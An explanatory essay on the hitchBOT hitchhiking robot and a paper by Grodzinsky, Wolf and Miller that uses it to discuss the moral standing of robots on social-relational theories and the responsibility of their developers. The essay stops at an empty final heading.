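# Frances Grodzinsky, Marty Wolf and Keith Miller on hitchBOT and the moral standing of robots

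## What was hitchBOT, and why did its destruction raise a moral question?

hitchBOT was a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking until vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia in August 2015. In *Applying a Social-Relational Model to Explore the Curious Case of hitchBOT* (2019), Frances Grodzinsky, Marty J. Wolf and Keith W. Miller use it to ask what moral standing a robot has with a stranger who meets it briefly, when neither its owner nor its operator is there. They conclude that a robot's developers, meaning the people who design, build and present it, bear some responsibility, even from far away, for how strangers come to relate to it. The paper dates from the 2016 annual meeting of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, and Springer published it in a volume of papers from that meeting, edited by Berkich and d'Alfonso.

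### The makers and their question

David Harris Smith and his wife, Frauke Zeller, created hitchBOT in 2013 as both a social experiment and a piece of performance art, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *hitchBOT*. Smith taught communication and media arts at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, and Zeller taught professional communication at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University).

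Smith and Zeller asked whether robots can trust people, reversing the question that films and newspapers tend to ask. In *hitchBOT*, Smith and Zeller (2017) compare the project to putting a letter in a bottle and throwing it into the sea, in the hope that a stranger will answer. The idea also drew on Smith's experience of hitchhiking at least 10,000 km around Canada in the 1970s, which was enjoyable despite the occasional dangerous driver. Hitchhikers have since become rare in Canada, and the couple thought that people overestimated the danger of strangers. They note that most Americans believed violent crime was rising every year, although it had fallen a good deal since the early 1990s.

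The experiment was mainly about people. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Hitchbot embarks on its great American road trip*, the two said they wanted to learn how people approach robots "in non-restricted, non-observed environments", meaning outside the laboratory and with no researcher watching. Leaving the robot unwatched was also risky. Zeller, who trained in human-robot interaction, recalls in Red Hat's *Humans as Robot Caretakers* that her first response to leaving a robot by the road was "We can't do that", because you never let your robot out of sight. She changed her mind, and the team went ahead knowing that the robot might come to harm, and built it cheaply, as BBC's *Can you murder a robot?* reports.

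### Body, voice and persona

hitchBOT's parts came from home and hardware stores and cost about $1,000. Comte (2014), in *Hitchhiking robot thumbs its way across Canada*, describes its body as a plastic beer pail wrapped in a solar panel, with swimming-pool noodles for arms and legs, rubber boots, and yellow latex gloves, one with its thumb out. A transparent cake saver on top held the LEDs that formed a smiling face. hitchBOT had to be light enough for one driver to lift into a car and small enough for the back seat, yet heavy enough to stay upright in the wind. It stood about 1.2 metres tall, roughly the height of a five-year-old, and came with a child's booster seat.

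A small motor let hitchBOT raise an arm to ask for a lift, but it could make few other movements and could not walk or roll. Its batteries ran for seven or eight hours, after which somebody had to plug it in, for instance to a car's cigarette lighter. The team made it dependent on people deliberately, and the magazine GOOD quotes Smith as saying that they had designed "something that actually needs human empathy to accomplish its goals".

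hitchBOT's conversation came from a script, so any curiosity a passenger might have heard in its remarks had been written by the team beforehand. In *Thumbs Up for the Hitchhiker Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Zeller explains that the team first settled on a personality, a fun robot that wants to explore the world, then guessed what people would ask it and wrote dialogue to match, with a few jokes. Speech recognition picked up what a driver said, and a program called Cleverscript supplied a reply. The team tracked the robot with a GPS unit, which also let the software bring up facts about the province or city the car was passing through, so a driver could have a simple chat with hitchBOT about the area.

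Online, hitchBOT posted on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram in the first person, as if the robot were telling its own story. But a human wrote the tweets, as Fraser, Zeller and colleagues mention in a footnote to *How do we feel when a robot dies?*. Press coverage sometimes missed this. New Statesman (2015), for example, credited the robot's artificial intelligence with the ability to tweet. This matters for any claim about people's attachment to hitchBOT, because the great majority of its followers never met the robot and knew it only as a character whose lines a person wrote.

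The whole design was meant to make people want to help hitchBOT. Zeller told Comte that the team wanted passers-by to think, "Yeah, I should stop to help that robot." According to *Bracelet*, the Canadian museum body Ingenium's catalogue entry for a souvenir the robot picked up on the road, the design put likability ahead of on-board intelligence and made the robot as simple, unthreatening and anthropomorphic (human-seeming) as possible.

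hitchBOT was thus a social robot, a robot designed to interact with people in ways that resemble dealings between persons. Definitions vary. Sugiyama and Vincent, in *Social Robots and Emotion*, quote a stricter one for the humanoid kind: "human-made autonomous entities that interact with humans in a humanlike way". hitchBOT meets the second half of that much better than the first. It was autonomous mostly in the sense that its makers were not there.

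### The journeys

hitchBOT set out from Halifax, Nova Scotia, on 27 July 2014. An older couple in a camper van picked it up first, took it camping overnight and passed it on to three young men from Quebec. Over the following weeks people took it to a wedding and to a First Nations powwow on Manitoulin Island, where it received an Anishinaabe name meaning "Iron Woman". Drivers signed its body and hung bracelets on it. It had 12,000 Twitter followers in less than a day, and the team sometimes had to switch off its public location so that crowds would not turn up at the homes of people who had taken it in. On 21 August, after 26 days, it reached Victoria, British Columbia.

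Two distances circulate for this trip. The planned route from Halifax to Victoria was about 6,000 km, the figure that Smith and Zeller use. The Canada Science and Technology Museum (2015) reports that the robot actually travelled more than 10,000 km, in 19 rides, and Fraser and colleagues give the same distance. The gap is probably the detours, since hitchBOT went wherever its drivers were going. (Ingenium's catalogue nonetheless gives "over 6,000 km" as the distance hitchhiked, and a German museum counts 18 lifts.)

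The robot that crossed Canada was then retired, and a second one made the later trips. Smith and Zeller kept a single identity for both machines, so to its followers hitchBOT went on travelling. The second robot left Munich on 13 February 2015 for a ten-day tour of Germany, followed by a television crew. In June it went to the Netherlands with Smith and Zeller. Reports of the destruction often say, correctly, that hitchBOT had already crossed Canada and parts of Europe safely, but the European trips are weaker evidence than the Canadian one of what strangers do with a robot when nobody is watching.

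The American trip began on 17 July 2015, with San Francisco as the goal. Smith and Zeller write that they set the robot down in Marblehead, a seaside town in Massachusetts. WOSU's public radio report *A Hitchhiking Robot's Journey West Ends Early ... In Philadelphia* (2015) gives the starting point as a museum in nearby Salem, though its photograph shows the first ride leaving Marblehead. As the makers checked the battery and took farewell pictures, the conversation program produced the line "I think I've changed my mind", which they later called spooky. hitchBOT took a week to get away from its starting point. It then went to a baseball game at Fenway Park in Boston and to Times Square, both on a "bucket list" the team had drawn up.

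### Philadelphia

In the early hours of Saturday, 1 August, Jesse Wellens, who made prank videos for YouTube, showed the robot around Philadelphia. At 3:57 a.m. he tweeted that he was dropping it off at Elfreth's Alley, an old residential street in the city centre. In *The Death and Lives of hitchBOT*, Smith and Zeller (2017) describe how attackers later tore off its arms, broke its legs, pulled out its electronics and left the rest in a park without its head. Nobody ever found the head. The robot had covered about 500 km of its American route.

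The makers learned of the attack from a photograph someone sent them. They could not trace the robot because its battery was dead, and its camera, which took a picture every 20 minutes, had not caught the attackers. Wellens and a fellow prankster, Ed Bassmaster, released what looked like security footage of the attack and later admitted that they had staged it. The culprits remain unknown, so nobody can say whether they saw hitchBOT as a famous robot, a large toy, or a bucket containing electronics worth stealing.

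The team announced hitchBOT's destruction in the robot's voice. They tweeted that day that the trip had to end for now, "but my love for humans will never fade". DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015) quotes the project's website: "my body was damaged, but I live on back home". In their own statement, the researchers called the destruction vandalism and added that "sometimes bad things happen to good robots".

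The first hitchBOT was still intact, covered in the signatures of people who had met it, and the Canada Science and Technology Museum acquired it that December. Smith and Zeller rebuilt its wrecked twin, which now stands in the HNF computer museum in Paderborn, according to the museum's page *hitchBOT*. In 2019 another version went to France to appear in a play called *Killing Robots*.

### A broken object or a victim?

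The police treated hitchBOT's destruction as ordinary property damage. DeKok (2015), in *No plans to probe hitchhiking robot vandalism*, reports that they would not investigate unless the Canadian universities that owned the robot filed a complaint. Smith and Zeller said they had no interest in finding the culprit or pressing charges. On this view, there is little left to discuss, because whoever broke the robot wronged its owners, and the owners' side chose not to pursue it.

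Many people talked about hitchBOT's destruction as a death. Newspapers announced it as one, journalists wrote obituaries, and Zeller said that children who adored the robot were heartbroken. The *Philadelphia Daily News* ran "CRUEL AND INHUMAN!" on its front page. Four years later, the BBC opened its report by saying that a hitchhiker had been murdered. Laura Blankenship of the Computer Science Teachers Association, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought the makers had their answer: "Humans might treat robots just like humans." Fraser and colleagues, who analysed tweets from before and after the attack, found the anger and sadness too intense for simple property damage. The robot's Twitter following also kept growing, from more than 49,000 two days after the attack (Darrow, 2015) to over 63,000 by December, according to the museum.

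Some people found all this absurd. *Don't you dare blame Philadelphia for hitchBOT's death*, an essay from the city's public broadcaster, WHYY, pointed out that the same issue of the *Daily News* had put that weekend's human casualties on page 12. They included a five-year-old girl injured by a hit-and-run driver.

Philosophers say an entity has **moral standing** if it counts morally, in its own right or through a relationship, so that others have reason to treat it well. A **moral patient** can be wronged, and a **moral agent** can do wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. A parked car is neither, so scratching it may wrong its owner but not the car. Whoever attacked hitchBOT was a moral agent, and the people who called its destruction murder were speaking as if the robot had been a moral patient.

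Many of the mourners seemed to be saying that somebody had done something terrible to hitchBOT. They may not have meant it literally, and there were human victims to be upset about. Drivers had looked after the robot for free, fans had followed it for a year, and its makers, Smith and Zeller, had lost their experiment. Counting these people as victims already goes beyond the police's view, because Smith and Zeller could waive their own complaint but could hardly waive a child's disappointment. Still, it doesn't account for the mourners' apparent belief that the robot itself had been wronged.

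That claim is hard to defend on the usual grounds. Cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog because it can suffer, but hitchBOT's tablet, LEDs and dialogue script gave no reason to think that it could. It is also unclear what the victim would have been, since the machine in the park was the second of two and the character people loved was still posting on Twitter after the attack. Smith seems to have seen the difficulty himself. In a talk some months later, which the McMaster student newspaper, The Silhouette, covered in *Remembering hitchBOT*, he said the robot had come to represent "the separation between matter and the special status of humankind". If hitchBOT was only matter, as its parts suggest, any moral standing it had must have come from something other than its internal makeup. Grodzinsky and colleagues look for it in the relationship between the robot and the person who meets it.

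## How could a robot's moral standing depend on its relationships?

The idea that a robot could count morally because of how people relate to it comes mainly from the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Coeckelbergh, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Vienna, proposed it in 2010 and has revised it several times since. Gunkel, of Northern Illinois University, reached a similar position by different reasoning. Both object to how philosophers usually decide what counts morally.

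### The argument from properties

Most philosophers take a **property-based approach**, on which moral standing depends on what an entity is like in itself. In animal ethics, Peter Singer and Tom Regan famously disagree about which property matters. Singer chooses the capacity to suffer. Regan chooses being the "subject of a life", which means roughly having wants, memories and expectations, and a welfare that matters to oneself. But both would settle the standing of a pig by finding out whether the pig has the property. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, writes out the reasoning they share:

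- A given being, x, has a certain property, p.
- Whatever has p also has a certain moral status, s.
- So x has s.

With a dog, p might be the capacity to suffer and s a claim not to be hurt without good reason. As far as anyone can tell, hitchBOT lacked p, so the argument doesn't establish that it had s. This doesn't prove that hitchBOT had no moral standing. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing without p can have s, which relational theorists deny.

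Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. Against the first, he points out that nobody can directly observe consciousness or suffering in another being, so we can never be certain that x has p. Against the second, he asks how we know that p is the property that matters, since we have no "Book of Values" to look it up in. In 2010 he had also raised a familiar problem from animal ethics. If the required property is a demanding one, such as rationality, small children may lack it, and few people would accept that small children have no moral standing.

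These doubts are weaker than they look. People can have good grounds for their beliefs about other minds without being certain of them, and there was little uncertainty about hitchBOT because its makers had written its dialogue themselves. Coeckelbergh partly accepts the point. When a commentator, Steve Torrance, told him that the demand for certainty belonged to the tradition he was attacking, Coeckelbergh agreed that a better theory should drop it. He also grants that Western societies used arguments based on properties to extend moral standing to slaves, women and some animals.

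Coeckelbergh's other complaint, which doesn't depend on scepticism, concerns how people treat robots. Owners of Pleo, a toy dinosaur, and elderly people who use Paro, a robotic baby seal, stroke their robots, talk to them and take care not to drop them. A defender of the property-based approach can call this a mistake, but ignorance can't explain it, because these people usually know that they have a machine. Coeckelbergh thinks that a theory of moral standing should make sense of such behaviour instead of dismissing it as childish.

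One can answer that explaining why people treat Paro gently is a job for psychologists, and that the explanation doesn't show that people ought to treat it that way. Coeckelbergh has since conceded that a person's caring about a teddy bear doesn't, at first sight, justify giving the bear moral standing.

### From properties to appearances

Coeckelbergh proposes a **social-relational model** as an alternative, in which an entity's moral standing arises from how it appears and is treated within social relationships. In the 2010 version, moral consideration is extrinsic, meaning that people give it to an entity in the course of living with it. The entity's features still matter, but only as people experience them. Sætra's (2021) critique of the model, *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, quotes its central requirement, "that we experience the features of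 the entity as they appear to us" within a particular relationship and its wider social setting.

The same kind of entity can therefore have different standing in different places. Coeckelbergh compared pigs in industrial meat production with animals kept as pets, and suggested looking at the relationships before asking what kind of animal a pig is. He thought a social robot should likewise count differently from a factory robot because of its part in people's lives, however intelligent either machine is. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether robots in general have rights. A particular robot might still create some obligations, weaker than rights, for the people involved with it, but Coeckelbergh said that nobody could specify these obligations in advance.

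By 2013 Coeckelbergh saw a danger in his own proposal. A philosopher could list a robot's relationships, much as others list its properties, and infer its moral standing from the list. Relations would then become "yet another abstraction", and the old doubts would return, since we would have to know which relations an entity really has and which of them matter. So he turned instead to the relationship between the entity and the person judging it.

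The new argument starts from the fact that humans ascribe moral standing, and do so in human language. By the time someone asks whether a robot counts, they already see it as something, perhaps a machine, a toy or a companion. None of these ways of seeing it is automatically correct, not even "mere machine". How the robot appears to someone depends on how people around it talk about it, the technology they are used to, and their culture and religion. Coeckelbergh calls this shared background a "form of life", a term borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, moral standing grows out of all this and does not exist beforehand: "What matters, morally speaking, is how the entity appears".

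He says that some ways of seeing an entity may be better than others, although people have to work out which in each case. He doubts that relations with robots will ever have the moral depth of relations with other people, and he looks for something between that and treating robots as mere tools. When an elderly person has become attached to a Paro, he thinks we should discuss the attachment rather than the seal's moral standing. That may be sensible advice for a nursing home, but it comes close to abandoning his original question about moral standing.

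### Gunkel and the face of the other

Gunkel's version draws more on Emmanuel Levinas, the twentieth-century French philosopher for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another person. For Levinas, the "face" of the other calls on me to respond before I have worked out what sort of being I am dealing with. The face in this sense is an appeal, and physical features such as eyes and a mouth are irrelevant. Levinas had only human beings in mind. Gunkel also puts the encounter before the classification, but he drops the restriction to humans.

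An LSE review of Gunkel's book *Robot Rights* quotes his claim that any entity we meet, including a domestic robot, is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us". Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* that he thinks people have to respond to others "even before we know anything at all about them". This fits hitchBOT's drivers rather well, since they had to decide whether to pull over before they knew anything about its software. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, quotes Gunkel's remark that the choice between "she", "he" and "it" is "not immaterial".

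In their joint chapter, *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) argue that the property-based approach has the order backwards, because people first treat someone as mattering and afterwards "find" the property that seems to justify it. They also describe how they differ. Gunkel is more concerned with otherness and with breaking down the division of the world into persons and things. Coeckelbergh focuses less on the standing of machines and more on the language, technology and social life that lead people to ascribe it. In recent work he has treated such ascriptions as a kind of performance, in which declaring that something has moral standing helps to give it that standing.

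The joint chapter leaves a tension unresolved. It makes moral status depend on "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships", which is very close to what Coeckelbergh warned against in 2013. Anybody could have observed hitchBOT's relationships on the night of the attack, because it had tens of thousands of followers and had been looked after by a series of drivers. If moral standing depends on those relationships, hitchBOT had it whatever its attackers thought. If it depends instead on how the robot appears to the person facing it, an attacker who saw a bucket of electronics may have faced something with no standing.

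### What is wrong with abusing a robot?

Coeckelbergh himself discusses hitchBOT in *Why Care About Robots?* (2018). He pairs it with Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot dog that the company's employees kicked on video to show that it could keep its balance. Viewers wrote "Poor Spot!", and after hitchBOT was destroyed in Philadelphia, someone wrote that America should "sit in the corner and think about what it's done". Coeckelbergh finds these reactions puzzling because both robots are machines, and he asks whether anything could justify them. He uses hitchBOT to pose this problem and never claims that it had moral standing.

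Two of the main moral theories offer little help. Duty-based ethics has traditionally concerned duties to human beings, and a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness and suffering they cause, finds no suffering in the robot. Coeckelbergh sees more promise in what Immanuel Kant wrote about animals. Kant thought that a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep does the dog no wrong. But the man "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs in his dealings with people. So the man has an **indirect duty**, one that concerns the dog but that he owes to humanity. Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, has extended the argument to robotic companions.

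Put that way, the argument seems to need evidence that people who are cruel to robots become crueller to people. Such evidence would probably be hard to get, judging by the long dispute over violent video games, where Coeckelbergh calls the evidence controversial. He therefore prefers an argument from virtue, which he considers probably the strongest ethical argument against mistreating robots. On this view, repeatedly abusing a robot forms a bad character, which is bad in itself, whether or not any person later suffers for it.

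The virtue argument explains what might be wrong with someone who spends every evening tormenting a robot pet. It is less useful for judging a single attack by unknown people, because we know nothing of their habits. The engineers who kicked Spot were testing its balance, so it would be odd to call the kicks cruel. If hitchBOT's attackers wanted its parts, their vice was closer to greed than cruelty.

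Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, takes a much simpler view. She argues that robots are property and that people have no obligations to them, although she leaves open that future robots might be different. On her view, whoever destroyed hitchBOT wronged its owners, and the Philadelphia police saw it the same way. The weakness of the property view shows when owners damage their own robot. It implies that Boston Dynamics could do as it liked with Spot and that viewers who felt the kicking was wrong had misunderstood what they were watching, a conclusion many readers will accept.

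*Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) introduces a proposal by Mois Navon that places robots between things and persons. Navon draws on writings on slavery by the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides and concentrates on the master's obligations, so a robot can remain property while its owner still has to treat it well.

Coeckelbergh objects that the Kantian and virtue arguments are entirely about people. Any standing they give the robot is indirect, or "weak", because it comes through the person who mistreats it. He wants an account that also covers the relationship. However, his own account still centers on people. Sætra points out that its "relations" run one way, since what happens inside the robot makes no difference to them. In later work Coeckelbergh has himself defended several indirect arguments, including that you should not hit a care robot if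 a patient has grown fond of it, out of respect for the patient's feelings. Applied to hitchBOT, this argument would give people a reason to leave the robot alone because its drivers and followers cared about it. That seems right, but it is a reason Kant could also have accepted.

### Does moral standing depend on who is looking?

If moral standing depends on appearances, the same robot can have it for one person and lack it for another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh list several critics, among them Vincent Müller and Anna Puzio, who fear that this leads to relativism and inconsistent judgments. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, argues that Gunkel's case-by-case method cannot tell people clearly enough what to do. Sætra gives the examples of a stranded man who befriends a volleyball in the film *Cast Away* and the many children who are devoted to a security blanket. If one-sided attachment is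 enough for moral standing, the volleyball and the blanket may have it too. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which attachments count, and it is unclear who should decide or by what criteria.

The best reply is that, on this theory, no individual decides moral standing. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that once a community has established moral standing, it becomes a social fact that limits what people in that community can sensibly say or do about it. Coeckelbergh compares it to money, a comparison he takes from the philosopher John Searle. A banknote is a piece of paper that counts as money because people collectively treat it as money, and one sceptic cannot make it worthless by disagreeing. Similarly, a vandal who saw only a bucket could not cancel hitchBOT's standing, provided it had any.

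This deals with the volleyball, but it makes another problem worse. Slavery was also a stable social fact, and the communities that practised it had settled ways of talking about who counted. We want to say that those communities were wrong, and that the people they enslaved had full moral standing all along. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also want to condemn slavery. They present their approach as a way of exposing how powerful groups have denied standing to others, and they describe their position as pluralism, in which people share norms but interpret them differently. Yet the most obvious reason the slaveholders were wrong is that enslaved people had two properties, the ability to think and the ability to suffer.

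A mixed view would avoid the difficulty. Anything that can suffer would have moral standing, whatever people thought of it, and relationships could give some standing to things that cannot suffer. Sætra notes that Joshua Gellers, a legal scholar, has moved in this direction. In 2010, Coeckelbergh resisted simply adding relational criteria to the others because he thought the two approaches rested on conflicting pictures of social life. For a case like hitchBOT, the mixed view looks better than either of its rivals because it protects those who can suffer and leaves open whether a robot that cannot suffer might have some moral standing.

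Sætra also objects that the relational approach is a "camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because people respond to a robot's properties. Drivers, for example, stopped for hitchBOT because it had a smile and a raised thumb. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to abolish properties. In their theory, properties matter as people perceive them within a relationship, but are no longer an independent test of what has moral standing.

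Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller still face a choice that Sætra puts to them, between counting only actual relationships and counting potential ones too. If only actual relationships count, I may owe something to the Paro I have lived with and nothing to the identical one in the shop. If the potential for a relationship is enough, every Paro counts, but that potential looks very much like a property of the robot. hitchBOT makes the choice awkward because the robot that Canadians drove across their country was not the one in Philadelphia. If only actual relationships with a particular machine matter, the second hitchBOT had no claim on the affection that the first had earned, unless the relationship was with the character the two machines shared.

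### Can a designer manufacture moral standing?

The makers of social robots choose how their robots appear, and Adrienne de Ruiter bases an objection on this. In *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), she argues that people often make mistakes in how they relate morally to others, and that social AI makes such mistakes more likely because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. It displays traits and imitates forms of interaction that would matter morally in a human being or an animal. She concludes that we can't assume these interactions have the moral significance they appear to have, and that we need further grounds for distinguishing relationships that properly confer moral status from those that don't.

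De Ruiter's argument is also a problem for the property-based approach, since a machine can display a trait it lacks. But someone who bases moral standing on properties can at least say that the mistake is believing the machine suffers when it only seems to. Coeckelbergh has given up the contrast between how a robot appears and what it really is, so he needs another way to describe the error. De Ruiter thinks the issue matters beyond robots, because some philosophers hold that human moral status also comes from how people treat one another.

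Coeckelbergh's 2018 paper contains one possible answer. He describes *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers in which metal machines groan and seem to be in pain. He answers the objection that the suffering is fake by saying that we can never be quite sure what another entity feels, so it may be better to err on the side of caution and respond. This is reasonable advice about fish, but it is much less convincing about machines that artists built to groan, or about hitchBOT, whose makers used a script and a cake saver to create its personality.

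A better answer comes from his 2013 paper, which treats a robot's appearance as something to examine. Technology and language shape how a robot appears, so we can ask who gave it that appearance and why. A robot that looks helpless so that strangers will give it a lift is different from one that looks helpless so that lonely customers will keep paying for it. This allows for criticism, but it doesn't provide the standard that de Ruiter asks for. To call the second robot exploitative, we have to appeal to the customers' interests, and how the robot appears to them won't show that those interests are being harmed.

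Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in the existing standards, including those of relational ethics, and propose basing moral status on the continuity of the relationship. This stricter test would favour a companion robot that somebody has lived with for years over one that a driver picked up for an afternoon. It would not settle the question of design, since a company can also build a robot to keep its owner attached for years. And if a robot's face and voice help to give it moral standing, the people who chose them helped create that standing.

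## What do Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller conclude about strangers and developers?

Coeckelbergh's main examples, such as Paro, are robots people know well. Grodzinsky and colleagues apply his social-relational model to robots people meet briefly, when neither the owner nor the operator is there. Their chapter cites two of Coeckelbergh's papers and none by Gunkel, although Gunkel's approach is close to theirs.

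### The argument

The owner's absence probably matters because an owner can explain what the robot is for, put right a false impression, or tell someone to leave it alone. A stranger who meets the robot alone has only its looks, its behaviour and whatever they have already heard about it. Developers control much of this, and a short meeting leaves little time to find out that a first impression was wrong. The argument then seems to run as follows:

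1. A robot's interface with people influences the social relationship between the robot and each person it meets.
2. That relationship influences the robot's moral standing with that person.
3. Developers design the interface.
4. So developers influence the robot's moral standing, and they "cannot wash their hands of responsibility" for it when the owner is away.

Psychologists can test the first step. The second is Coeckelbergh's theory, but people who reject it could still accept most of the conclusion if "treatment" replaced "moral standing" throughout. If an interface influences how strangers treat a robot, its developers bear some responsibility for that treatment, whether or not the robot has moral standing. The argument also needs the premise, missing from the list, that people are responsible for the effects of what they design. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller had defended this premise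 in earlier papers.

Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller conclude that developers must take care over the interface and consider how it affects the relationship. This doesn't make developers solely responsible, or settle whether they should make a robot more or less likeable. They could go wrong either way, by building a robot that attracts more devotion than a machine deserves or one that people feel free to kick.

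The chapter covers robots ranging from non-social to fully social. Even a non-social robot has some kind of interface. The chapter cites a 2015 Bloomberg News report about people crashing into driverless cars, probably as an example from the less social end. A driverless car has no face or life story, but other drivers still have to guess what it will do next. hitchBOT belongs much nearer the social end because it smiled, talked and had a biography, though its conversation was too limited to make it fully social.

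An interface in this sense probably includes language. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller observe in a note that hitchBOT's handlers call the robot "who", a pronoun people usually keep for humans, and describe it as developing friendships. The paper's keywords include **anthropomorphic framing**, which means giving a robot a name, a story or personal pronouns so that people see it as similar to a person. A driver who had read hitchBOT's tweets had therefore begun a relationship with it before seeing it by the road.

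### Relationships between people

Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller also claim that developers are responsible for how social robots affect the quality of human relationships. This claim doesn't depend on the social-relational model. It could be true even if no robot ever had moral standing, because the people whose relationships suffer are moral patients on anyone's view.

The chapter cites *Alone Together* (2011) by Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) quote her later warning that robot companions offer children "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". They add that a child might come to prefer a robot that always agrees, and that relatives might visit an old person less often because they think a robot pet is company enough. They admit that there is little evidence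 on children, since no researcher could ethically leave a child with only robots for friends.

These worries are about robots that people live with. A brief encounter with hitchBOT wouldn't make anyone give up a friend, so it must affect human relationships in some other way. hitchBOT gave strangers a reason to deal with one another, as when the couple in the camper van passed it on to three young men from Quebec. Its destruction had a smaller, negative effect, turning people elsewhere against Philadelphia. If developers are responsible for the harm that robots do to human relationships, they presumably also deserve some credit for the good.

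### Trust, deception and the earlier papers

The three authors had been writing about developers for years. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) complained that research on trust concentrated on artificial agents and the people who encounter them, and neglected the people who design and deploy them. They defined an artificial agent as a program or robot that acts autonomously, interacts with its environment and adapts to it. hitchBOT hardly adapted at all, so it fits this definition loosely. The three warned that an agent's seeming autonomy "may mask the role of the developers" but does not absolve them of responsibility. The chapter reaches a very similar conclusion but adds moral standing.

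The 2011 paper sorts trust into eight kinds, according to whether the one who trusts is human or artificial, whether the one trusted is human or artificial, and whether they meet physically or electronically. A driver who let hitchBOT into the car was a human trusting an artificial agent in person. A person wrote hitchBOT's tweets, so its Twitter followers were trusting a human electronically, though they may have thought they were trusting the robot.

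Grodzinsky and colleagues also argued that people need to be able to identify the agent they are dealing with, or their past experience of it may mislead them. Smith and Zeller gave two machines the same identity, so an American who trusted hitchBOT because of its Canadian journey was relying on another robot's record. This did no harm because the machines were so alike. Grodzinsky and colleagues also thought that making agents more human-like could make them less reliable and less transparent, and they preferred agents to be "boringly predictable".

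Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf made deception their main subject in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust* (2015). They asked when a developer may build deception into a computer artifact, and whether trust is warranted when it comes from technological "enchantment". Both questions apply to a robot whose makers designed it to win people over.

Advice to developers about trust does not carry over easily to moral standing, even though people give both to a machine partly because of how it presents itself. Trust can turn out to be misplaced, for instance when the machine fails, so it makes sense to tell developers to build agents that are worthy of it. The social-relational model has no similar check on moral standing. If standing comes from the relationship, it is hard to say what would make a robot worthy of it, and so hard to say when a developer has encouraged people to give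 too much.

### A driver, a passer-by and an attacker

In a hypothetical example that is not from the chapter, three people come across hitchBOT in Philadelphia. A driver has picked it up, asked it about the city, heard a joke and strapped it into its booster seat. A passer-by sees a bucket, some pool noodles and a pair of rubber boots, and takes them for scrap. The third person attacks it for its electronics and gives no thought to its smiling face. This motive is an assumption, because Smith and Zeller write that unknown assailants destroyed the real hitchBOT while it was waiting on a park bench.

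Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller write of a robot's moral standing "with each person it encounters". Taken literally, this means that hitchBOT has some standing with the driver and little or none with the passer-by. That seems harmless. The driver would feel bad about leaving it in the rain and the passer-by would not, and neither need be mistaken.

The attacker is a harder case. If hitchBOT has no standing with him, then he did not wrong it, and his indifference excuses him. On this view, an attacker who had chatted with the robot first and felt a twinge of guilt as he pulled off its arms would have done something worse than one who felt nothing. But people ordinarily tend to think callousness makes an offence worse.

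Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that moral standing is up to the community, not to one vandal. This restores the charge against the attacker, but it fits poorly with the idea that standing varies from person to person. The two ideas can be combined if the community sets a minimum and a personal relationship adds to it. The driver would then owe hitchBOT more than the attacker did, but the attacker would still owe it something. The chapter's conclusion allows this reading but doesn't require it.

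The attacker is still to blame, because he destroyed something that belonged to other people and that thousands more cared about. Even if he had never heard of hitchBOT, he could see that somebody had made it and that it wasn't his. He might escape the further charge of having wronged the robot, a charge that proponents of the property-based approach also reject.

### Does the developers' share reduce the vandal's?

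A vandal is no less responsible for damaging a robot if its developers share responsibility for how strangers relate to it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had already addressed this point in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2012), which discusses "The Rules", five principles that more than 50 people from nine countries, including the three of them, had signed. Under the second rule, responsibility for a computing artifact is "not a zero-sum game", so one person's share does not shrink because others are involved too. This is surely right, since someone who steals a bicycle from an unlocked shed is no less a thief because the owner forgot to lock it.

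Under the Rules, designers are responsible for an artifact and its foreseeable effects, and people who knowingly use it are responsible for their use. Grodzinsky and colleagues also consider people who are affected by an artifact but don't use it, whom they call the "penumbra". A driver who plugs hitchBOT into the cigarette lighter is a user, while the penumbra includes the passer-by and perhaps the children who followed the robot online.

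Even if the attack was the vandal's fault, the developers might share some responsibility. On a strict view, people are responsible for a harm only if they caused it and intended it. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, adopt a looser account from Helen Nissenbaum, who has written on accountability in computing. On her account, people are responsible if they were one significant cause among several and failed to take adequate precautions. Smith and Zeller were one cause, because they sent the robot out alone. Whether their precautions were adequate is more debatable, but the robot was cheap and their side bore the material loss. They might have to answer for the distress of people they had encouraged to care about hitchBOT, which is a much smaller matter than the attack itself.

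Smith and Zeller accept some responsibility in general terms. Responding to the fear that robots will turn on us, they write that people create these technologies and "bear the ultimate responsibility for their design". They also expect machines to "embody and perhaps exacerbate familiar human problems". The word "ultimate" is stronger than anything in the chapter's conclusion, but the statement covers only the design. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller extend responsibility to the relationships that the design encourages, including those with people the designers will never meet.

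### Could the developers have foreseen it?

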